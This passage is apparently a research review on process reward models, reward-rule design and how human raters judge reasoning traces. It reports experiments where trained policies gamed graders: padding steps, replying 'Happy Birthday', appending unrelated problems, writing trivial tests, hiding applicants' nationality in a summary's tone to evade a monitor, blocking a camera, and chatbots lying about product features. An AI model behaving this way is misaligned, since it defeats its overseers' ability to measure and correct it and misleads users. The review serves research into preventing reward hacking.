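Some failed attempts have no faulty step to mark. Fan and colleagues note that an AI agent can fail a task because it left out an action, gathered too little evidence or explored without getting anywhere. A rater could accept every step of such an attempt and still reject the attempt as a whole.

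### What the raters saw

None of these comparisons kept the raters' question fixed and changed only how much of the trace they saw. In the DeepMind study and the large OpenAI comparison, people read the trace to produce step labels, while a program checked only the final answer to produce answer labels, so the kind of label and the information behind it changed together. The small-scale OpenAI experiment and the maths experiment of Lee and colleagues separated the two by deriving both kinds of label from the same judgements, but neither varied how much of the trace the judge saw.

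The raters' view of solutions changed between the first and second phases of PRM800K, though nobody planned this as an experiment. In the first phase, raters judged the next step of an unfinished solution, which had no ending to influence them. In the second, the solution was complete before they started. Lightman and colleagues didn't test what difference this made, and it would be hard to work out from the labels now because the solutions also changed, with 85.1% ending correctly in the first phase and 13.2% in the second.

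Lee and colleagues also trained their two generative models on different amounts of each trace. The outcome model trained on whole traces, while the process model trained on each trace only up to its first error. The process model still had to judge whole traces in the test, so its poor results might be partly due to that mismatch as well as to its labels.

One of their checks did change the reward models' input. They kept the last step of each trace, which contained the answer, and replaced the earlier steps with steps from other traces. The outcome models became much less accurate, so these models must have been using the earlier steps even though each training label applied only to the whole trace. But irrelevant steps may mislead a reward model in a way that missing steps would not, so the check doesn't show how well the models would have done with the answer alone.

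In a direct test, two groups of raters would judge whether the same steps are valid. One group would see each trace only up to the step in question, and the other would see all of it. Training identical reward models on the two sets of labels would then show whether reading the rest of the trace had helped. The test should include many traces like B, where the groups are most likely to disagree because only one of them knows that the final answer is correct.

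## Training experiments that reward step scores directly

The OpenAI team used step scores only to choose among solutions that a policy had already written. Rewarding a policy with these scores is a harder test, because training pushes the policy to write whatever scores well, whether or not it is sound. In most of these experiments, the researchers kept what the grader saw and was asked the same, and varied how they turned its step scores into a reward.

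### What each scoring rule pays for

A grader gives each step a score, and the developer needs a rule for combining the scores. Suppose a sound step scores 0.9 and a bad one 0.1. A trivial remark, such as x ≠ 7/3 in the algebra problem, scores 0.95 because it contains so little to get wrong. The table applies five rules to four invented responses, with the bad step in the middle.

| Rule | Five sound steps | Four sound steps, one bad | The same plus five trivial steps | One trivial remark, no solution |
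|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.50 | 3.70 | 8.45 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.845 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Last score | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Padding the flawed solution raises its average from 0.74 to 0.845 without fixing anything. A sum rewards length, so the padded solution gets almost twice as much as the sound one. The minimum stays at 0.1 however much padding the policy adds, but it rewards very short responses. None of the rules ranks the sound solution first. The sum ranks the padded one first; the average, product and minimum rank the lone remark first; and the last score ties those two for first place.

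Both exploits occur in practice. Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which policies trained on maths wrote many correct but unnecessary steps, or hardly any steps, without becoming more accurate.

A policy may also be able to raise its score by making each step longer. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened steps by duplicating text or having a model reword them without changing the meaning, and found that the longer versions scored higher. When they corrected a reward model for this bias and used it to pick one of 16 solutions, average accuracy on two benchmarks rose from 57.9% to 61.5%, and the chosen solutions were about 40% shorter.

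### From sums to minimums

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small model on competition maths, adding the sum of a reward model's step scores to a reward for correct answers. The trained model was less accurate than one rewarded for correct answers alone. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote "Understand pattern" (scored 0.98) and "Find known numbers" (0.97), and eventually steps containing only an emoji (0.20) or the word "nothing" (0.13). Even these low scores increased the sum because they were above zero. The response earned 146.42 in total, while a correct answer was worth 1.

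Gao and colleagues tried two remedies, Clip and Delta, and both stabilised training. Clip subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.9, the sound solution in the table gets 0 and both flawed ones get −0.8, so padding doesn't raise the total. The lone remark also gets 0, so the reward for a correct answer has to separate it from the sound solution. Delta uses the differences between neighbouring scores, so the intermediate scores cancel out of the total, as they do with progress labels.

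DeepSeek gave up on process reward models early in its work on R1, partly because it feared reward hacking. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which maps how research projects changed course, lists three other reasons: steps are hard to define in general reasoning, intermediate steps are hard to check for correctness, and a learned step reward needs its own retraining pipeline. The company did use a learned reward model for helpfulness, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the policy hacked it, which hurt the policy's performance on complex reasoning.

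*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) attributes training collapse mainly to summing step scores. Its reward model learned from the human labels in PRM800K and gave wrong steps negative scores. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of all scores from that step onwards. In one failed solution, the opening remarks about how to approach the problem scored well and the calculations scored badly. Training therefore made the remarks more likely and the calculations less likely, which taught the policy to plan without solving anything. Training collapsed after 25 rounds. By round 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

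Their alternative credits every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one with that lowest score, and gives later steps no credit. With this rule and no answer checks, the policy reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from training on correct answers. It also learned faster, matching the other policy's accuracy on one benchmark after about 30% as many rounds.

The 49.3% is the score of the best version saved during training. At about round 270, the policy started replying with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it doesn't detect that no solution follows. A rater who sees only a prefix would have the same difficulty unless told that the response has ended.

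Checking answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this failure and raised average accuracy to 53.3%. Most of that gain came from one competition, the 2023 AMC, where accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 60% for either reward alone. Averaged over the other four benchmarks, all three methods were within a percentage point of each other. On two other base models, combining the two rewards led by 2.0 and 2.7 points.

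Answer checks didn't always keep training stable. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, the policy began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. Neither the answer check nor the reward model penalized the repetition, and training collapsed within five rounds.

### Step scores as the only reward

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the 2024 AIME, using one of two open reward models as the only source of reward. Policies reached reward scores above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but the two reward models led to very different text.

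One of them, from Skywork, estimates the chance of success after each step, so the team used its score for the final step as the reward. During training, that score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. The model being trained wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning.

Tiwari and colleagues reworded the policy's solutions to 2025 AIME problems, without changing the mathematics, to find out how much of the gain came from style. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the policy before training. Wording therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after the rewording, but accuracy was so low that this isn't good evidence of better reasoning.

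The other reward model, from Qwen, looks for the first error, so the team used its lowest step score as the reward. Within 100 rounds the score reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. By then the policy gave only one reply, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This reply, the lone remark from the table, contains no error, so a grader that checks only for errors is correct to pass it.

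AIME problems are very hard for a policy this small, so it had little chance of earning reward by solving them. That may be why it collapsed so quickly, while the larger policy Cheng and colleagues trained on easier problems, using the minimum step score, improved for many rounds before it failed.

When Tiwari and colleagues reworded existing solutions, or made them longer or shorter, scores changed by an average of 0.04 or less. This conflicts with the length bias that Zheng and colleagues report, perhaps because the two teams rewrote steps differently and tested different reward models. The Skywork model that Tiwari and colleagues tested was also larger than the one used in training. Still, style can affect a reward model's scores once a policy has trained against them, even if it has little effect on the scores of ordinary solutions.

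In another test, they showed the models only the solution, without the question. This lowered the Qwen model's score by just 0.07 on average and the larger Skywork model's by 0.20. If a grader scores a solution almost as highly without seeing the question, it probably isn't checking closely whether the solution answers the question.

### Exploits and fixes in ScalePRM

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a grader to check every step in writing and then give a verdict on the whole solution. For its training labels, another model judged each step 16 times without a reference answer, and they took the majority verdict. They then tried four ways of turning the grader's output into a reward, and the policy learned to exploit each of them.

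| Reward | What the policy learned to do | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the whole solution | Append an unrelated problem that it could solve | One answer, with nothing after it |
| 60% verdict, 40% share of steps judged correct | Split simple operations into many steps | None reported, and the lowest accuracy of the four |
| Verdict applied only to the steps that agree with it | Write more and more steps | Penalty tied to the number of steps |
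| Verdict plus step scores divided by the number of steps | Put the whole solution into one step | Penalty tied to the number of steps |

In an example of the first exploit, the policy had to work out how many minutes a walk took. It answered 2.5 instead of 204, then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2. The grader gave it full marks, apparently because it judged the matrix problem instead. Without rules about format, rewards reached their maximum within 50 to 100 rounds, while accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero.

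Splitting a failed solution into more steps can give it a large advantage in training, even if its reward rises only slightly. A failed solution with one wrong step out of five earns 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32 for its share of correct steps. With one wrong step out of ten, it earns 0.36. This training method divides each advantage by the spread of rewards within the group. In a group of two attempts that earn 0.32 and 0.36, the advantages are therefore −1 and +1, the same as if one had failed completely and the other had succeeded. When the verdicts within a group are all the same, the number of steps can thus determine which attempts training favours. On one problem, the policy took 19 steps after 80 rounds of training and 39 steps after 270, with the same correct answer both times.

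The third reward did not punish correct steps in a failed solution or reward incorrect steps in a successful one. However, the grader missed most of the errors in long solutions, so writing more steps left more of a bad solution unpunished. With the fourth reward, a whole solution written as one step could earn the full step score of 1, while each step of a longer solution earned only a fraction.

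With the format rules in place, reinforcement learning that used the verdict on the whole solution as the reward raised the model's average score on six benchmarks from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for training on known answers. As a control, Rahman and colleagues assigned rewards by coip flip, which brought no improvement.

The 47.4% result is often more interesting for developers without answer keys, but it didn't come from rewarding step scores. The grader checked the steps and then gave one verdict on the whole solution. The written checks seem to have mattered, because a grader that labelled steps without written explanations led to only 44.1%, even though it was slightly better at finding first errors on ProcessBench. The best evidence for using the step verdicts themselves comes from the third reward, which reached 44.0% on three of the benchmarks, presumably with the penalty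 in place, compared with 41.1% for the whole-solution verdict alone.

Developers can also combine step scores with a check on the final answer. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) warns that policies often "farm" partial credit by repeating early steps. In its worked example, a correct final answer earns the full reward regardless of the step scores, and a known near miss earns 0.6. Step scores count only for other answers, and a solution that repeats itself without making progress loses 0.3.

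### Rewards based on the first mistake

*Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses step feedback to decide which part of a failed attempt to penalise. A teacher model reads each attempt alongside a reference solution and finds the first mistake. In a failed attempt, everything from that mistake onwards gets the usual negative advantage, and everything before it gets λ times the advantage of a correct attempt. The method then shifts all the advantages so that they average zero.

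In trace C, the second and third lines would count against the policy. The first line, 5x = 2(3x − 7), earns as much credit as a line in a correct solution if λ is 1. If λ is 0, it earns no credit of its own but is not penalised. Han and colleagues compared the settings on four maths benchmarks, using their strongest teacher.

| Reward | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
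| Correct answers only | 61.7% | 1,279 |
| First mistake, λ = 0 | 65.7% | 1,506 |
| First mistake, λ = 0.5 | 64.7% | 1,481 |
| First mistake, λ = 1 | 64.0% | 1,959 |

Giving full credit for being on track made solutions less accurate and 30% longer than giving no credit did, probably because a policy can earn more reward by extending the valid part of a solution before it reaches the difficult step. Han and colleagues also had to count any attempt that exceeded the length limit as wrong from the beginning, because the teacher might otherwise approve a long prefix that contained no mistake but never reached an answer.

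They also tested whether the gain came from locating the mistake or just from having a teacher. When the same teacher gave only a verdict on each whole attempt, average accuracy was 62.4%, 3.3 points lower than with λ = 0. They repeated the comparison across two policies, three teachers, and two subjects, maths and programming. Locating the mistake did better in 11 of the 12 cases, by up to 3.4 points, and tied in the other. Since the same teacher judged the attempts in both versions, this is good evidence that more precise labels can help train a policy.

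The method aims for correct answers more than valid derivations. The teacher's instructions say that a solution with a matching answer is almost always correct and that slips with no later effect don't count, so Trace B might well pass.

### What carries over to human raters

Process reward models are trained to imitate whoever or whatever supplied their labels, so some of these failures happen because the imitation is imperfect. A person marking maths would not give credit for "Happy Birthday". Retraining the reward model on such responses might fix these cases, but the policy may then find others.

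Padding is a different problem because raters can reward it without making a mistake. If "on track" means that nothing is wrong so far, they are correct to approve every trivial but true step. PRM800K has a neutral label that separates such steps from progress, but this distinction is lost if the developer counts neutral steps as good. Counting them as good made little difference when choosing among finished solutions, but it could do more harm in training, where the policy can respond by writing more neutral steps.

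Longer traces also leave less time for each step. A rater with ten minutes has about 32 seconds per step for the 19-step solution in *ScalePRM* and about 15 for the 39-step version. If raters then miss more errors, as the grader did in long solutions, padding could increase a policy's reward even when every rater is trying to judge validity.

None of these experiments had people rate a policy's steps while it trained. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, which used critiques people had already written. They trained models to compare two responses, write a critique and pick the better response. Existing models often picked the better response for bad reasons. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest they tested, gave a flawed critique with 26% of its correct choices.

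Wang and colleagues therefore added a reward for critiques that made the same main points as a person's. This raised accuracy on all seven of their benchmarks, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. A critique scored higher the more of the person's points it covered, and lower if it added surplus points. Scoring coverage alone tended to cause reward hacking, because a model can cover more points by listing every objection it can think of. A critique earned the added reward only if the model had picked the right response. When they removed that condition, accuracy fell on most of the benchmarks, and the critiques stopped improving later in training.

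## Experiments on telling raters how the attempt ended

A rater who judges a prefix doesn't know how the attempt ends. Telling raters the ending would prevent failures like the "Thank you" replies in *Stop Summation*, but it can make their feedback worse. The main experiments on this question come from outside mathematics, in programming, loan decisions, shopping and surgery.

### Rewarding forecasts instead of results

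In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue that the reward should not depend on how the attempt ended. They are concerned with reward hacks of two or more steps, in which an early action sets up a later reward. A rater might see nothing wrong with any single step.

MONA is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and it works as follows:

1. The policy takes one action, such as writing a set of tests for a program.
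2. An overseer, who can be a person or a model, predicts how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what happens next.
3. The action's reward is this forecast plus anything the action earns immediately.
4. Training uses only that reward to make the action more or less likely.

In the last step, ordinary reinforcement learning, unlike MONA, also credits an action with all the rewards that come after it. A policy trained with MONA can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer recognises as useful.

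In the first of three test environments, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. A grader scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the task they covered. The code's reward was mainly the share of these tests it passed. Suppose ten varied tests and ten copies of one easy test both earn 0.09 for correctness, and the code then passes 60% of the varied tests but all the easy ones. Ordinary training credits the varied tests with 0.69 and the easy ones with 1.09, so it teaches the model to write easy tests. MONA credits both sets with 0.09, so it doesn't favor easy tests.

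The real models behaved much like this. When asked to sort a list, the model with ordinary training wrote the same test ten times. The test used a list that was already in order, and the model's code returned the list unchanged. The MONA model earned less measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

The second environment is closer to a reasoning trace. A model summarised a loan application, then read only the summary and accepted or rejected the application. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned the applicant's nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality always predicted it. The model received 1 point for making the rewarded decision and −1 for making the other one, so it could average at most 0.4 if it ignored nationality.

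The model with ordinary training scored above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe English applicants in a more negative tone than otherwise identical Welsh ones, and to use that tone when deciding. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions. The monitor may have made little difference to either result. In one run the team accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, yet the model with ordinary training still hid the applicant's nationality in its tone.

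The third environment was a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the attempt when it saw a box go in, but an agent that blocked the camera with one box could then push in both and get double the reward. Agents that planned many steps ahead learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped. The MONA agent's forecasts came from a policy that already solved the task properly, which made its overseer better than any real one. When the team added noise to the forecasts, the agent had to plan further ahead to do well, but even with a lot of noise, some planning distances gave good performance without the hack.

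In the two language-model tasks, both methods used the same scores from the same graders, who saw the same material and were asked the same questions. The methods differed only in how far back they applied later rewards.

In a further loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave the summary to a fixed copy of a model, let it make the decision, and used the result as the summary's reward in place of a grader's rating. The hack returned, even though each action still received only its own reward. The policy learned to write summaries whose tone led the fixed model to the decision that nationality predicted. The team concludes that approval should depend on whether an action looks good to the overseer, not on what it leads to. This rules out step labels from continuations, such as those in *Math-Shepherd*, which score a step by what happens after it.

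### What forecasts cost

If the overseer's forecasts were perfect, MONA would find the best possible policy. If the forecasts accurately predicted how well an expert would do from each position, the policy would do at least as well as the expert. In practice, MONA misses good actions whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that top players first thought was a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would have forecast a poor result from the move, so MONA probably wouldn't have taught it.

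Prefix raters judging whether a step in a maths problem helps would have the same trouble with an odd substitution that becomes useful twenty lines later.

MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected output. It could also earn more reward by making an action look more useful than it is, since the overseer's forecast of the action's usefulness is part of the reward. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. They didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks they thought developers could still detect and patch.

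### Showing raters the consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in the same month, argues for the opposite design. It studied chatbots that advise people on what to buy, where to eat and which course to take. The value of such advice depends on what happens after the person follows it. A rater who scores the conversation when it ends has to predict this, relying on what the chatbot said.

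Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer has it. An honest chatbot tells the customer this, and the customer buys nothing, which is worth 0. A dishonest chatbot says that one of them has 8K, and the customer buys it. The purchase would be worth 1 if the claim were true, but is worth −1 because it is false. A customer who believes the claim with probability p expects to gain p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Before the television arrives, the lie therefore gets a better rating than the truth whenever the customer thinks the claim is more likely true than false. After it arrives, the lie scores −1 and the truth scores 0.

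Liang and colleagues call these two kinds of value foresight and hindsight. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so they simulate them:

1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbots of two shops and decides what to buy from each.
2. A language model acting as a simulator reveals what happened. In the main version, called partial hindsight, the customer learns only whether the purchase met the requirement.
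3. The customer then says which shop gave better service.

The simulator has to work from the facts about the product, not from the chatbot's claims. Otherwise, a chatbot that promised 8K might get credit as if the television really were 8K. As long as the simulator doesn't use the chatbot's claims, it can be inaccurate without rewarding the chatbot for lying.

Both conditions used the same kind of label, a preference between two shops, but differed in what the rater saw. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters served as both the customer and the simulator. The score was −1 if the purchase missed the requirement, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid.

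A small Llama model trained by reinforcement learning on immediate feedback reached a satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average purchase scored −0.71. Training with partial hindsight lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised the average purchase score to 0.18. When the small model itself served as the simulator, the average purchase still scored 0.12, which supports the claim that the simulator needn't be very accurate.

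Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in the two ways. The participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after choosing, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Purchase score | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
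| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before learning the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, so a developer couldn't have used those ratings to identify which one was misleading them. The participants tested finished chatbots and didn't supply the training labels. A separate check tested whether a model could replace human raters, and the model's preference matched that of the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios.

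Raters given partial hindsight can still miss a failure. In one published example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot said that only option A, at $950, had them, but option B also had them and cost $770. The customer bought A and found that it had adjustable racks, so nothing seemed wrong. By the team's measure this purchase scores 770/950, or 0.81, but the customer would have no reason to rate it below 1. This resembles the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues describe, except that here the rater is missing a fact about the consequences. A version of hindsight that reveals all the relevant facts would expose the error.

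Farquhar and colleagues note that *RLHS* deals with sycophancy, which a model can carry out in a single answer and which MONA doesn't claim to stop. They object that feedback on outcomes brings back hacks that span several steps. They would rather keep judging by foresight and help overseers see through misleading answers in other ways. In the shopping task, though, nothing in the conversation would have revealed the lie, so the overseer would need some other way to look up the product.

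### How an ending biases a judgement

Knowing how an attempt ended can distort a rater's judgement even when no one has manipulated the ending. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each one from −3 to 3. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have an operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician went ahead, and the operation succeeded in some versions while the man died in others.

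The students saw both versions of each case, spaced apart in the list. They rated the decision 0.70 points higher on average when it turned out well. They favoured the successful version in 44% of pairs and the failed one in 9%, and rated the rest equally. Seven of the last eight students told the researchers that outcomes shouldn't affect the rating, but they showed the bias too.

Another of the five experiments gave students a reason to prefer the person who lost. They imagined a classmate choosing decks of cards for both of them, where each would win $20 if the card drawn was red. The classmate drew first from a deck with an unknown mix of colours and then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has fewer red cards, but not after a red one. Yet when the classmate had won both times, 13 of 29 students became more willing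 to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. When the classmate had lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart surgery case in a preregistered online study of 692 people. Each person saw only one ending. When the physician made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient decided, the gap was 0.77 standard deviations. Participants who said outcomes shouldn't count still rated successful decisions higher, though there were only 44 of them. Most participants thought outcomes should count, unlike the few students Baron and Hershey asked. A developer who wants raters to ignore the ending would therefore have to explain why, and the explanation might not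 be enough.

Neither study included people who weren't told the outcome, as Aiyer and colleagues point out, so the results can't show whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both. For reasoning traces, the answer would affect which labels to distrust. Raters who know the ending might be too lenient about the sign error in trace B, which reaches the right answer, or too harsh on the good first line of trace C, which doesn't.

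The effect may be smaller in algebra, because a rater can check whether someone expanded a bracket correctly, while deciding whether an 8% risk of death is worth taking is a matter of judgement. The bias seems most likely to matter where a step is too hard or too vague for the rater to check.

It is also unclear how people respond when someone with outcome bias rewards them. *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting* (Loewenfeld, 2025) describes a plan to test whether bonuses set by someone with this bias lead people to choose worse gambles. A policy trained on ratings from people with the same bias could face the same incentive.

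### What the ending reveals

Baron and Hershey accept that people should sometimes consider outcomes when judging decisions. They gave their raters everything the physician knew, so the patient's death gave the raters no further information about the quality of the decision. If the physician had known things the raters didn't, a bad outcome would have been fair evidence of a bad decision. Baron and Hershey add that outcomes are especially useful when the decision maker has a motive to deceive the person judging.

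Whether showing raters the ending helps depends on what they can learn from it and how far the policy can control it. This explains much of the apparent conflict between the studies.

| Task | What the ending shows | Can the policy control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping advice | Whether the product has the feature | No, but it can influence which product the customer buys |
| Code with the model's own tests | Whether the code passes | Yes, by writing easy tests |
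| Loan summary | Whether the decision matched the data | Yes, by hinting at nationality |
| Surgery with known risks | Whether the patient was lucky | No |
| Maths with a known answer | Whether the attempt reached the answer | Yes, but not always by valid steps |

The product's features show how good the chatbot's advice was, and the chatbot can't change them. Showing them to the rater corrects a false belief. Passing the tests would also be good evidence about the code if someone else had written the tests, but when the model writes its own, a pass may show only that they were easy.

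The loan task is harder to classify. The model couldn't alter the data, so any match was real. But the developer wanted decisions made without nationality, and using nationality was the surest way to get a match. Trace B has the same problem, since its answer of 14 is correct but its derivation is wrong.

### Telling a rater the right answer

For a maths problem, "the ending" can mean the correct answer or the answer the model reached. Lightman and colleagues gave the PRM800K raters the correct answer. This can help a rater check a prefix without revealing how the attempt ended.

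The correct answer to the algebra problem is 14, so a rater can substitute it into the second line of each trace. In trace A, 5x and 6x − 14 both equal 70. In trace B, 5x is 70 but 6x + 14 is 98. In trace C, 6x − 7 is 77. The rater finds both errors without reading to the end. The policy can't change the correct answer, so this information is as safe as the facts about the television. Knowing the answer would also expose a trace that misstates the problem at the start and then correctly solves an easier one, as long as the easier one has a different answer.

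Substituting 14 for x can show that a line is true, but not that it follows from the line before it. Many steps in a longer proof have nothing to substitute into. In subjects without known answers, raters can only be told the result the model claims.

Knowing the model's answer is a more mixed benefit. Suppose a rater is unsure whether a step is valid and puts the probability at 70%. Attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time after a valid step and 10% of the time after an invalid one. If the rater learns that the answer was right, the probability that the step is valid should rise to 0.63/(0.63 + 0.03), or 95%. If the answer was wrong, it should fall to 21%. Using the outcome this way is sensible because it gives the rater information they lacked.

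Suppose that training on final answers has taught the policy to reach the right answer after 60% of invalid steps, by guessing or by making a second error that cancels the first. A right answer then raises the probability that the step is valid to only 78%. A rater who still relied on the old figures would approve too many bad steps, and the feedback would reward the policy for writing more of them.

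Raters who have already found an error have no reason to change their minds when the answer matches. A rater who has worked out that 98 isn't 70 knows the second line of trace B is wrong, and excusing the error because the trace ends at 14 would be outcome bias.

A developer could try to get the benefits of both views by asking raters twice. Raters would first judge the prefix with the correct answer beside it, and the developer would record their verdicts. Raters would then see the rest of the trace and could revise a verdict if they learned of a specific mistake they had missed or the purpose of a step that had looked pointless. They couldn't revise a verdict only because the trace's final answer matched the correct one.

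## Experiments with people reading reasoning traces

Asking raters twice helps only if they can find errors in the text they read. Experiments on whether they can have mostly used short traces with planted errors. These experiments varied the layout of the reasoning, but none compared raters who saw a whole trace with raters who saw only part of it.

### Finding a planted error

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people recruited in university classes read reasoning traces in six formats. GPT-5 wrote the traces for grade-school maths problems, logic puzzles and questions that combine facts from several passages. In the plain format, it solved the problem step by step. In other formats, it wrote a plan and then carried it out, split the problem into subproblems, or filled in a general template.

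The team kept only the 27 of 140 problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats. They then planted one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the traces. They asked every participant which step, if any, was wrong. The table gives the results for four of the formats. The second column counts only people who named a step, since some said there was an error but couldn't tell where.

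| Format | Noticed an error in a flawed trace | Named the right step | False alarm on a sound trace | Chose it as most helpful overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 11 of 50 |
| Plan, then solve | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 13 of 50 |
| Subproblems | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 11 of 50 |
| Template | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 7 of 50 |

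People nearly always noticed that something was wrong, whatever the format. How well they could locate the problem depended on the format, and the most popular format was among the worst for this.

These results rest on small numbers. The plain and planned formats differed by only three responses in false alarms. The difference in locating errors is too large to be explained by chance in the responses, but each of these two formats had only six flawed traces, so one or two awkward errors could explain much of it. None of the 12 people who found the faulty step in a planned trace could name the type of error, compared with 10 of 21 for plain traces, which suggests that the planted errors weren't equally clear.

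The task was also easier than real rating because traces averaged fewer than four steps and each person judged six versions of the same problem, so they could compare the versions.

If the false-alarm rates are roughly right, they matter most when errors are rare. If one trace in ten has an error, 57% of the traces that raters flag would be flawed at the plain format's rates, compared with only 36% at the planned format's rates, where most of the penalties would fall on sound reasoning.

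*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that seems to point the other way. The researchers gave 125 undergraduates ten grade-school maths solutions each, of four to seven steps. Students who read plain text identified the faulty step 66.1% of the time, compared with 79.3% for those who clicked through one step at a time, 80.1% for those who read a version laid out like computer code, and 85.2% for those who saw a diagram of the steps. All four groups took about a minute per solution.

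Nine of the ten solutions each student read contained an error. A student who rejected all ten would therefore have scored 90% on the simpler question of whether each solution was correct, while the best group scored only 85.6%. Asking students to name the step containing the error is a better test because they couldn't do well by rejecting everything. Since each student read only one correct solution, the study provides little evidence about how often students reject correct solutions.

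The two studies probably got different results because they changed different things. Zhou and colleagues displayed the same solution in four ways, while Lim and colleagues had the model write a different text for each format. Displaying the same steps more clearly seems to help. A plan or a template adds text that the reader also has to check, and one error may then have two plausible locations.

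The interface showed one step at a time, but students could click to the end and back before answering, so they weren't limited to a prefix view. It also added colour coding and a summary of the problem, so the gain can't be attributed to the gradual display alone.

Lim and colleagues also asked which step led most directly to the answer. Participants' agreement beyond chance was low, at 0.30 out of 1 for plain traces and 0.26 for planned ones, even though they had few steps to choose from. Model graders had the same difficulty in *PRO-Step*, so replacing them with people wouldn't make it easy to judge whether a step helped.

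### Long traces

A real reasoning trace can have a hundred steps or more, including false starts. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) gave nine experienced users of reasoning models a flawed trace to diagnose, then surveyed them. Several complained that the trace was too long and had no summary. Four said they couldn't connect premises to conclusions, which the team links to places where the model branched or went back to correct itself.

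The nine also looked in different places. One began by asking whether the model's plan was reasonable, another went to the key assumptions and results, and another looked for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. The survey is small and covers only what people say they do, but if raters skim this differently, they could easily report different errors in the same trace without being careless.

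Labelling larger units can reduce the load. The annotators for *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) labelled 1,236 traces averaging 4,418 tokens, each divided into about 16 sections. For every section, they recorded separately whether it introduced a new strategy, whether it was useful and whether it contained an error.

Larger units lose detail, though. Chen and colleagues found that these labels left out errors the model might have corrected later, so they had people relabel 13 of the traces sentence by sentence. Of the 2,030 sentences, 1,171 made a checkable claim. The other 42% were remarks such as "Let us consider this approach", which a rater has to read but can't mark right or wrong.

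Many of the remaining errors may not affect the answer. *ReasoningFlow* found that most wrong steps in reasoning models' traces were not used to derive the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. Models labelled the data for this analysis, but the finding held with a different labelling model. Asking raters to check only the steps the answer depends on would spare them from checking abandoned reasoning, but someone has to identify those steps first.

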